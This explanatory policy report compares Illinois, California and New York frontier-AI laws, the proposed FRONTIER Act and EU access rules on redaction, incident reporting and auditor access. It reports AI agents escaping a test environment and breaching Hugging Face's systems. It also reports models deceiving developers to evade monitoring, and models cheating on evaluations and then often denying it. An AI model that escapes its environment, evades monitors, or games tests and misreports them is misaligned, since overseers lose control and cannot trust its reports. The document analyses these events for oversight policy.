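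The developer first needs a permitted ground for each redaction. It may remove information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Public safety would justify removing the prompts, and the training method may be a trade secret. Removing the score of seven out of twelve is harder to justify, because avoiding embarrassment isn't a permitted ground.

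A redaction must also be "necessary" to protect the interest that justifies it. If removing a test's prompts is enough to protect public safety, the developer has no good reason to remove the whole account of the test. The permitted grounds for redaction are narrower in one respect than those in FOIA, which also lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information that isn't a trade secret.

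The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version. For example, it might write that it removed two paragraphs of test prompts because they could help someone make a biological weapon. Readers could then judge whether the reason made sense. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be or clearly require a separate entry for each redacted passage.

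The developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This limit is reasonable in some cases, since saying that a paragraph describes an unpatched flaw in a particular server would tell attackers where to look. But the developer decides how far the concerns extend. It could say only that it removed material "for security reasons", and outsiders could not tell whether a fuller description would have been dangerous.

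The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, which would let an investigator compare it with the redacted version if a dispute arose. Illinois also gives the developer's auditor access to the unredacted versions, starting in 2028.

California and New York word their redaction rules almost identically, with the same grounds for redaction, the same required description and qualifier, and the same five-year period. Neither state gives an auditor access to the unredacted originals. In all three states, the redaction rules apply only to documents that developers publish, so they don't authorize a developer to redact an incident report before sending it to the state.

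The description resembles the withholding index in a FOIA case, but no judge reviews it. Under the state AI laws, the developer first decides what to redact, and outsiders have no procedure for contesting that decision. A reader who thinks a redacted training method is already public knowledge can write to the company or complain to the attorney general, but can't demand a ruling. The attorney general could sue over a document that doesn't comply with the law, so the requirement that redactions be "necessary" has some force.

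A developer can keep information out of a release report more easily by omitting it than by redacting it. The law requires summaries, so the developer can write one that never mentions the prompts or the training method, and it then has nothing to redact, describe or keep. The redaction rules will matter more for audit reports, which someone other than the developer writes. For release reports, the ban on misleading statements is probably the more important protection.

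### How chemical companies have to defend their secrets

Two older federal laws protect trade secrets without letting the company decide what qualifies. Both require the company to explain why the information it claims as a trade secret deserves protection, and both let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reject the claim.

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The act requires companies to tell state and local authorities about hazardous chemicals on their sites, and many must also report the toxic chemicals they release. Section 322 lets a company withhold a chemical's specific identity as a trade secret, but the company must still give the chemical's general class and can't use the section to withhold the quantity or the hazard.

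The company sends the EPA two versions of its filing, one with the chemical's name and one without. It must explain how the name meets four conditions: the company has kept it confidential, no other law requires its disclosure, disclosure is likely to cause substantial competitive harm, and competitors could not readily discover it by reverse engineering.

Anyone can then petition the EPA to disclose the chemical's name, even without knowing what it is. The agency has 30 days to decide whether the company's explanation would be sufficient if it were true. If it would be, the company gets 30 days to supply detailed evidence, and the agency decides whether the name is a trade secret. Either the petitioner or the company can go to court if the EPA rules against them.

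Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress rewrote in 2016, relies more on routine checks by the EPA. A company must substantiate most confidentiality claims when it submits the information, except for some categories such as sales figures and customer names. The EPA must generally review two groups of claims within 90 days: those for the identity of chemicals already on the market, and at least a quarter of the others that need substantiation. A FOIA request can also prompt a review. If the EPA rejects a claim, it gives the company its reasons and time to sue before releasing anything. Protection for information that needs substantiation usually lasts ten years, and the company must justify the claim again to extend it.

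The Toxic Substances Control Act also generally denies confidentiality to health and safety studies of chemicals on the market. The EPA can still protect parts that reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. A similar rule for AI would make the seven-out-of-twelve score public but protect the training method.

Publishing the prompts used to test an AI model for weapons risks might help someone misuse the model, a risk that seldom arises when a toxicity study reports the dose at which a solvent harms the liver. An AI version of the disclosure rules would therefore need to allow redactions for security as well as trade secrets, and it would need reviewers qualified to assess both. They would have far fewer claims to review, since only a few companies release frontier models.

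A state could easily copy the most useful part of these laws by requiring developers to file the unredacted version and a full explanation of the redactions with an agency. Officials would then see what the developer had withheld from the public, even if they rarely overruled it. But holding the originals would make the agency a target for thieves. It might be safer for officials to read the most dangerous passages at the company.

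### Why records requests can't reach the confidential filings

Section 15(f) of the Illinois Act exempts "any report" of a critical safety incident from the state's freedom of information law, along with summaries of internal-use risk. It also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that reach the state, and reports from employees about dangers or violations. The clause on employee reports mistakenly cites Section 30, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20.

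California's exemption also covers employee reports. The state's constitution requires the legislature to explain any law that limits access to government records. For this exemption, the legislature said the filings may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

That reason would justify withholding some passages for some time, but the exemption covers the whole report and has no end date. If a model injured someone in 2026 and the developer fixed the problem within a month, the state could still refuse to release the report in 2036. The state wouldn't have to show that release would cause harm, whereas a federal agency generally would under FOIA.

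New York's exemption may not cover the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that developers must send to the state. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) exempts incident reports and "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. The mismatch probably arose because New York moved that duty out of the section on the framework, where California has it. If a requester argued that the summaries aren't exempt, the state could reply that section 1421 requires the framework to deal with internal use, so an assessment under the framework is "pursuant to" that section. The state has the better argument, because the law elsewhere requires officials to restrict access to these reports.

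Officials in all three states may send incident reports to other government bodies. New York specifically exempts the copies from its public records law, but no state can exempt a record from the federal FOIA. If California sent an incident report to a federal agency, someone could request the agency's copy. FOIA's exemption for information protected by other statutes covers only federal statutes, so the agency would need another ground to withhold it, most likely the exemption for confidential commercial information.

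The same thing could happen on a larger scale if Congress created its own reporting system. Each state law lets officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of a state report. New York would still require the developer to send the state a copy of the federal report at the same time. California's law has no such condition, so its emergency office might stop receiving reports from developers that chose to comply with the federal rule. Journalists would then have to request those reports under FOIA.

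The public records exemptions in California and New York cover developers' reports, but don't expressly cover officials' emails about how the office handles those reports or a count of how many it has received. Officials could claim other exemptions for these records, particularly if an email quoted a report. But a request for the office's procedures is more likely to succeed than a request for what a developer told it.

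### Which incidents count

A confidential report is useful to the state only if the developer has to file one. All three laws limit the duty to a "critical safety incident", which can happen in four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
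- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

Stealing the weights of even the most capable model doesn't trigger the first rule if nobody is hurt. The second rule depends on the laws' high threshold for catastrophic risk. A fall of any size in the developer's share price doesn't count towards the property damage in that threshold.

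In the summer of 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this, but California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law defines reportable incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

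The lack of physical injury affects OpenAI's duty to report more than the fact that it was running a test. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in the rule on deception, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls. A test of hacking skill may not qualify, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was conducting. If the agents had disabled a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control even though it began in a test.

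The deception rule might have covered the breach if the agents had deceived OpenAI. Disguising traffic to fool a monitor would be deceptive, but finding an unguarded internet connection isn't obviously so. Even if the agents had been deceptive, their behavior would have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer judges that first, using evidence the state doesn't have.

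The narrow definition was partly a late compromise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that lawmakers also weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents. The California act defines incidents differently in two chapters. In the whistleblower chapter, unauthorized access to weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property, but the chapter that requires incident reports omits this criterion.

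Limiting reports to actual harm spares officials from sorting through every failed test and minor security lapse, but it also excludes the warnings that would be most useful for preventing harm. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because the same fault may cause a crash next time. Similarly, an agent that breaks into one company without hurting anyone could do much more damage at the next one. KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, which can't be determined from the reports that companies must file under present rules.

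OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover events like the Hugging Face breach. But in the statement Engadget quoted, OpenAI asked for monitoring, which would help the state only if developers also had to report what they found.

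In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. Any change to the definition of a reportable incident would need new legislation. SB 53's annual review of definitions covers only those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large developer.

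New York may be able to add requirements faster, because its law authorizes the new office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements by regulation, including information after a critical safety incident. The office could use that power to ask for the causes and fixes that the short initial report omits. It might also try to require reports of near misses, although a developer could object that the legislature had already decided which incidents developers must report.

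## Legal rights to inspect: regulators, auditors and researchers

The disclosure laws let a developer write its own account of its models and, in most cases, make the initial decision on whether an incident is serious enough to report. A right to inspect lets someone else see the evidence behind that account. Illinois gives this right to an auditor the developer hires. The European Union gives it to a regulator and, for large online platforms, also to academic researchers.

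### What an Illinois auditor may see

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's Act requires large developers to hire an auditor starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with all of section 10, which covers the developer's framework, release reports, summaries of internal-use risk, misleading statements and redactions. An auditor could therefore compare a confidential summary with the assessment behind it, or report that a developer had removed a test score only because it was embarrassing.

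The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so it falls outside the audit. An auditor who found an unreported incident could still raise it if the developer had broken its own framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. But a developer that followed a slow procedure in its framework and missed the state's 72-hour reporting deadline might still pass the audit.

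Section 10(d) entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Documents are enough for much of this work. For example, to check that a developer added a filter when a model scored above the limit on a biological weapons test, the auditor can read the dated test logs, compare the score with the release report, and look for a record that engineers switched on the filter.

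The Act doesn't mention interviews, new tests or access to the model. A developer that wanted to refuse them could argue that "reasonably necessary" only determines which materials the auditor gets, and that employees and running models are not materials. The Act's next sentence supports this reading because it lets the developer restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials", which makes sense for papers and files but not for an interview.

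However, the auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for them. An organization chart may show that the head of safety can stop a release, but to find out whether she can in practice, the auditor would want to ask her whether she has ever tried and, if so, interview the others involved.

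Section 10(d) also requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". Nobody has written standards with that name for AI, but the phrase comes from financial auditing, where auditors ordinarily gather evidence by questioning staff and by repeating checks that the company says it carried out, which is called reperformance. An auditor who only read documents might therefore fall short of the Act's standard.

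These arguments make a fairly good case for interviews. The case for access to the model is weaker, because a compliance auditor mostly needs to know whether the developer ran its tests, and can often learn that from the logs. But testing the model sometimes gives better evidence. For example, a configuration file may show that a filter is on, but sending the model a request that the filter should block checks this more directly and takes a few minutes. An auditor could reasonably ask to do that. A month of new experiments on biological weapons would be harder to justify under a law that covers only whether the developer followed its rules.

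Other legislatures have avoided this problem by listing what auditors can access. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give their auditors access to "all relevant data and premises" and to answer oral or written questions. Illinois could have used the same wording. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, but not what either company wanted in the access clause.

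The clause has two other gaps. It requires that the auditor "shall be granted access" but doesn't name who must grant it. The duty presumably falls on the developer, but a cloud provider may hold some of the logs and a contractor may have run some of the tests, and the Act places no duty on either. The Act also sets no deadline for granting access, so a developer could produce a crucial file the week before the report is due.

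The Act doesn't appoint anyone to decide what is reasonably necessary when the developer and auditor disagree. The auditor has some leverage because the lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results. A developer that can't get a signed report risks a fine for failing to have an audit done. The report must also describe the audit's methodology and the kind of information reviewed. Readers who see a list of policy documents and no interviews can discount the conclusion, unless the developer has redacted the list.

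### Who receives the Illinois report

The auditor gives the report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The developer must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Section 10(d)(4) doesn't provide for the state to receive the full report, contrary to some law firms' summaries for clients. If the agency or the attorney general asks for access to the report, the developer need only provide it "with redactions".

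That last provision is odd, because the officials will already have a redacted copy. One possible explanation is that the copy they get on request may contain fewer redactions than the public one. The Act permits only redactions necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets and public safety. It may be necessary to hide a dangerous prompt from the public, but not from an official whose copy is exempt from the state's freedom of information law. A developer could reply that the Act has a single list of grounds for redaction and does not distinguish between readers.

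The legislature did expect that the state might sometimes hold the full report. Section 15(f) exempts unredacted audit reports, along with the auditor's notes and working papers, from public records requests when they are "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general. A developer might hand over these documents voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain them in a lawsuit. The developer must keep an unredacted report while it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterward. No retention rule covers the working papers, and the developer may forbid the auditor to keep any materials. By the time of a lawsuit, the state might be able to read the auditor's conclusion but not the notes showing how the auditor reached it.

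The public version must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and include any recommendations for improvement. The auditor has wide discretion in deciding what counts as substantial compliance. A developer that skipped one of forty required tests might have substantially complied, and the omission would appear in the report only if the auditor thought it material.

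An auditor who finds something dangerous has no express duty to warn the state. Suppose an auditor reads an internal assessment in February 2029 and concludes that an unreleased model is close to escaping the company's controls. The developer may have imposed confidentiality requirements, which the Act allows. The Act's whistleblower protections for employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents are written for a developer's own staff and probably don't cover an auditor's. The state might first learn of the danger from the redacted report, up to 30 days after the developer receives it.

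Developers may eventually be able to satisfy Illinois law by following federal rules. The state can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The FRONTIER Act might qualify, but the September accord between AI companies and President Trump probably wouldn't, since AP describes it as voluntary.

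### The two auditors in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give different rights to its two kinds of auditor. One checks a large developer's compliance, and the other, called an independent verification organization (IVO), judges whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate.

| | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
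| Question | Has the developer complied with section 10 of the Act? | Has the developer complied with its framework? | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other information | The same, all unredacted |
| When the developer must give access | No deadline | "Timely" | "Timely", upon request |
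| Frequency of reports | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who gets the full report | The developer | The developer, and the Commerce Department if the published copy has redactions | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

The clause on compliance audits repeats much of the Illinois text word for word, but it has a longer list of what the auditor may see. The list includes "personnel", so the auditor could interview staff. It also includes "systems", which would presumably cover the model and the tools the company uses to monitor it. The auditor could still demand only what is reasonably necessary to check compliance.

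The bill's compliance auditor would have a narrower job than its Illinois counterpart. It would have to check only the developer's framework, not the release reports or redactions. But the framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so a developer couldn't make the audit easy by promising almost nothing.

The bill is confusing about who would see the compliance auditor's full report. One provision has the developer send a redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US attorney general, and any state attorneys general who have opted in. Another lets the Under Secretary and the US attorney general see a redacted copy on request. But under the bill's general rule on redactions, a developer that redacts a publication must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Read together, these provisions give the Under Secretary both versions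 and the attorneys general only the redacted one.

Once the full report reached the Commerce Department, it would probably be an agency record under FOIA. The bill's FOIA exemption for the IVO's reports and supporting materials covers only material disclosed under section 5, and the compliance audit is in section 4. A reporter could therefore request the full compliance report, and the department would have to justify withholding any of it under the ordinary exemptions, most likely the one for confidential commercial information. The gap looks like an oversight that Congress could easily correct.

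An IVO would have stronger rights. A very large developer would have to give it "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, for both continuous monitoring and periodic assessments. Rep. Trahan's office summarizes this as access "at any time", but the bill's wording is weaker, since a developer that took ten days to arrange an interview could argue that this was timely. The developer could impose only reasonable and narrowly tailored security and confidentiality rules on the IVO, and the IVO would have to describe any material limits on its access in its report.

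That last requirement matters because an IVO's judgment of adequacy depends heavily on what it was allowed to test. If a developer let the IVO test a model with its safeguards but not without them, the IVO couldn't easily tell whether the model was incapable of planning an attack or merely refused to. The requirement would at least ensure that officials reading the report knew this question was open.

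The IVO would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't see the final version first and ask for changes. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. The Under Secretary would receive a summary including that opinion within 30 days of the original report, and the public would get a redacted copy by the same deadline.

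Frontier models change too quickly to rely only on a report every six months, so the bill would require an IVO to send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that new information had invalidated its earlier finding. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or to see whether another assessor could reproduce the findings.

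Unlike Illinois auditors, an IVO would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce if it determined that a model's poor safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have to do so as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use.

The 72 hours would start when the IVO made its determination, so an IVO that got alarming test scores and spent two weeks repeating the tests would still be on time. Some delay is sensible, since a false alarm could interrupt a product that millions of people use. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one, which gives an IVO little help in deciding when to stop checking and make a determination.

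IVOs couldn't begin work immediately. If a bill with this text became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have to hire an IVO within one year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one able to take a client. If that licence were issued in December 2027, their deadline would be December 2028. Compliance audits would start sooner, by 1 March 2028.

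### Other American proposals

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, named third-party auditing as one of the few measures that both large developers and safety advocates support. The two groups may support different versions of it, since a company could welcome an auditor who reads its documents but oppose one who can question its engineers at short notice.

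Lori Trahan plans revisions that would expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, Broadband Breakfast reported. Under the July text, an IVO can recommend a correction and tell the government that the developer's response is inadequate, but the Secretary can restrict a model only in response to imminent catastrophic risks.

Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under a plan proposed by Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, the government would test high-risk systems in its own isolated facilities before companies could release them, and its inspectors could shut a system down in an emergency, Broadband Breakfast reported.

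State legislators have also proposed IVOs and similar bodies. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certified developers would gain a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked an organization's demands for access could go without it. Virginia's HB 797, from 2026, also proposed independent verification of AI.

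California's AB 1405 focused on auditors rather than developers. It proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These measures could help a developer or reader judge whether an auditor was reputable, but they wouldn't give the auditor any right of access.

### How the European regulator can inspect a model

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act let the European Commission, acting mainly through its AI Office, inspect a developer's model without waiting for an auditor's report. The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers began in August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

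The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91, it can request the technical documentation that developers must already keep, and any additional information it needs to assess their compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent.

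Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending the office an alert. Before any evaluation, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

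A developer might tell the Commission that its new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help, while the scientific panel warns that it can. The AI Office could ask for the developer's test logs and find that staff tested only the version sold to customers. That version refuses most hacking requests, so the tests would be weak evidence of what the model could do if someone got around the refusals. The office could then request access to a version with fewer safeguards and appoint outside security specialists to test it. If their work raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk, and could even restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

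Article 92 allows access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the tester's software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. It also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention the model's weights, which contain what it has learned, whereas source code mostly determines how to train and run it. But "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover access to weights, perhaps on the developer's own computers. A developer would probably object that an API was sufficient, and the Commission would have to explain why it needed more.

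The Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how evaluations work and how it selects the experts. The experts must be independent of AI developers. They could be hard to find, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for those developers or under contract to them.

These powers are stronger than an Illinois auditor's in that the Commission can test the model, choose its own experts and receive the results directly. But the Commission has no duty to inspect any developer regularly, whereas every large developer in Illinois will be audited every year. Articles 91 and 92 also don't provide for visits to the developer's offices or interviews with its staff, although the Digital Services Act gives the Commission both powers over the largest online platforms.

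The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation's results, and the Commission's officials and experts must protect the developer's confidential information. A member of the public could ask for the report under the EU's rules on access to documents, but the Commission could withhold it to protect its investigation or the developer's commercial interests.

### What the Code of Practice offers outside evaluators

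Developers can also let outsiders test their models under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the terms for outside evaluators.

That chapter has two sets of access terms. One applies to the formal evaluations a developer carries out on a model with systemic risk. The developer must include qualified independent evaluators alongside its own staff, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. A developer can also proceed without them if it has searched early enough and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

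Under the code, evaluators need adequate access to the model and enough information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, access may include a version with few safeguards or some of the model's internal signals. These requirements go well beyond the Illinois clause, but they rely heavily on the word "adequate", and a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about whether two weeks is adequate for a new kind of cyberattack test.

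The other set of terms applies after release. Developers should give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, evaluators should be able to read that too. Developers must publish their criteria for selecting applicants.

The code also bars the developer from training its models on these evaluators' tests without permission, and from retaliating against them for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules. For example, they mustn't deliberately disrupt the service or misuse their access in a way that endangers the public. The developer can generally delay publication for up to 30 business days, and for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase a systemic risk.

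These terms are useful to academics who want to test a frontier model, but don't give them a right to access. The developer writes the criteria and chooses among the applicants. If it rejects a researcher because her last paper embarrassed the company, she can complain to the AI Office, but the code has no procedure for appealing the decision.

### Researchers who choose their own questions

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can obtain data that a platform doesn't make public, and the company doesn't decide whether they get it. The article applies to the online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

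The researcher applies to a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. For many American companies, that country is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to children or elections, or the platform's efforts to reduce them. Successful applicants must make their results available to the public free of charge.

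If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a request with a deadline. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In either case, it must propose another way to give the researcher what she needs. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

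A psychologist might want to know whether a video platform recommends extreme dieting to teenage girls. She could ask for anonymized viewing histories and the results of the platform's own experiments with a new recommendation feature, which the Commission's detailed rules list among the data researchers can seek. The platform might object that the results reveal how its ranking system works, and offer to remove the formulas and let her read the rest on a secure computer. The coordinator could accept the offer, or conclude that the psychologist needs the formulas to answer her question.

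Under the Illinois Act, the same psychologist could not obtain an AI company's research on teenagers who use its chatbot. The company's auditor could see it only if it was relevant to compliance, and the audit concerns catastrophic risk. Article 40 lets researchers investigate harms that neither the company nor the legislature thought to include in an audit. It also requires the company to explain any objection to someone who can overrule it.

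The process can be slow. The Commission's detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, almost three years after the Digital Services Act entered into force. Applicants must belong to a research organization, which excludes most journalists. The right covers only data, so researchers can study records of what a platform did but can't insist on running new experiments on its systems.

Article 40 doesn't cover frontier models as such. A chatbot that searches the web could come under it if the Commission designated the service as a very large search engine, but that wouldn't give access to the developer's tests of an unreleased model. A legislature extending the idea to AI would need a coordinator with enough technical staff to judge, for example, whether releasing biology test results would help someone make a weapon.

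The design would work best for test results, safety assessments and anonymized usage records. It would be much riskier for weights, because a coordinator can cut off a careless researcher's access to data, but nobody could recover weights that had already been copied.

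## The kinds of access an auditor can be given

The Illinois Act entitles an auditor to "materials", the FRONTIER Act would add "personnel" and "systems", and the EU's code of practice offers evaluators "adequate" access. How much an auditor can find out depends on what these words cover. An auditor who can only type questions into a chatbot may find that it gives dangerous advice, but can't tell whether the company left its worst test results out of a report.

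### The model itself

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. To test whether a chatbot will explain how to write ransomware, for example, the auditor can phrase the request in several hundred ways and read the answers. One harmful answer proves that the safeguards can fail, but several hundred refusals don't prove that they always hold, because another phrasing might work.

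*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes a central objection to black-box access, which is that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a model will behave. The paper also notes that black-box access doesn't let an auditor study the parts of a product separately. When a chatbot refuses, the model may have declined, or a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter.

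Grey-box access adds some internal signals or controls, which can help an auditor estimate how likely a model is to do something it rarely does. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting to comply with a particular harmful request. An auditor who sent the request 1,000 times would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing only refusals, but one who could read the probabilities might spot the risk after sending it once.

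Some auditors can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose. If a model refuses to discuss an attack but explains it after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, its safety training had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's internals, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect the result. An auditor might use these to check whether the model has a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a secret trigger sets off. Finding the trigger by trying inputs from outside could take impractically long. White-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), although the size of frontier models makes a comprehensive search expensive. Methods for interpreting activations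 are also imperfect, so finding no backdoor doesn't prove that there isn't one.

Researchers disagree about how to classify some kinds of access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts most of it as grey-box. The 2026 paper also counts access to a version of the model without safety training as black-box, because the auditor still sees only its outputs. A contract that promises "grey-box access" therefore needs to list the tools the auditor will get.

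### Documents, people, logs, time and computing power

Suppose a developer states in its release report that it removed papers on virus engineering from the training data. An auditor with documentary access can check this by searching the data and reading the filtering rules. Questioning the model gives much weaker evidence, because a model trained on the papers may refuse to discuss them, and one that wasn't may have learned similar facts from textbooks. Internal test reports are also useful because they show whether the developer tested the model only with its safeguards on.

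Records often show what happened but not why. A change log might show that engineers relaxed a filter in March, but an auditor may have to interview them to find out that they did it because customers had complained about false alarms, and that nobody had repeated the safety tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, considers access to people the most important kind. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving access to nothing. That is too strong for a simple compliance check, but it applies to any question about how a company makes decisions.

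Access to logs and live systems matters most for risks inside the company. An auditor might ask whether the developer would notice one of its own AI agents using a password without permission, and whether anyone would act on the alert. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that testing the model from outside can't answer this, because the answer depends on how the model interacts with the company's monitoring and staff. The auditor would need to see which actions the monitors cover, try to evade the monitors, and trace some alerts to the person responsible for handling them.

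Logs also show whether the version the auditor tested is the one customers use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn about "configuration drift", in which a company changes a filter, a tool or the model's standing instructions after a test. The audit's finding may then no longer hold for the product.

Auditors also need complete transcripts of their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). When the institute asked the models about the cheating, they admitted it less than half the time. An auditor who saw only the final scores could have mistaken some of the cheating for skill.

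Auditors need time to read transcripts and design good tests. An auditor with one week can try known attacks on a filter, but can't find out whether an attacker would get past it after studying it for a month. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With a longer window, however, the developer may change the model before the auditor finishes.

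Computing power limits how many tests an auditor can run. To measure how often an AI agent succeeds at long hacking tasks, an auditor might try 40 tasks 25 times each on three versions of a model. If each of the 3,000 runs takes four hours, the tests would take 500 days one at a time, or five days with enough computing power to run 100 at once. An auditor with less computing power would have to make fewer attempts and might miss a rare success.

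An auditor can use records of how much computing power the developer used to check whether it has trained a model it didn't declare. The auditor compares this total with the training runs the company reported. If a large amount is unaccounted for, the company may have kept poor records or hidden a model.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

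| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning; a version without safety training; filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
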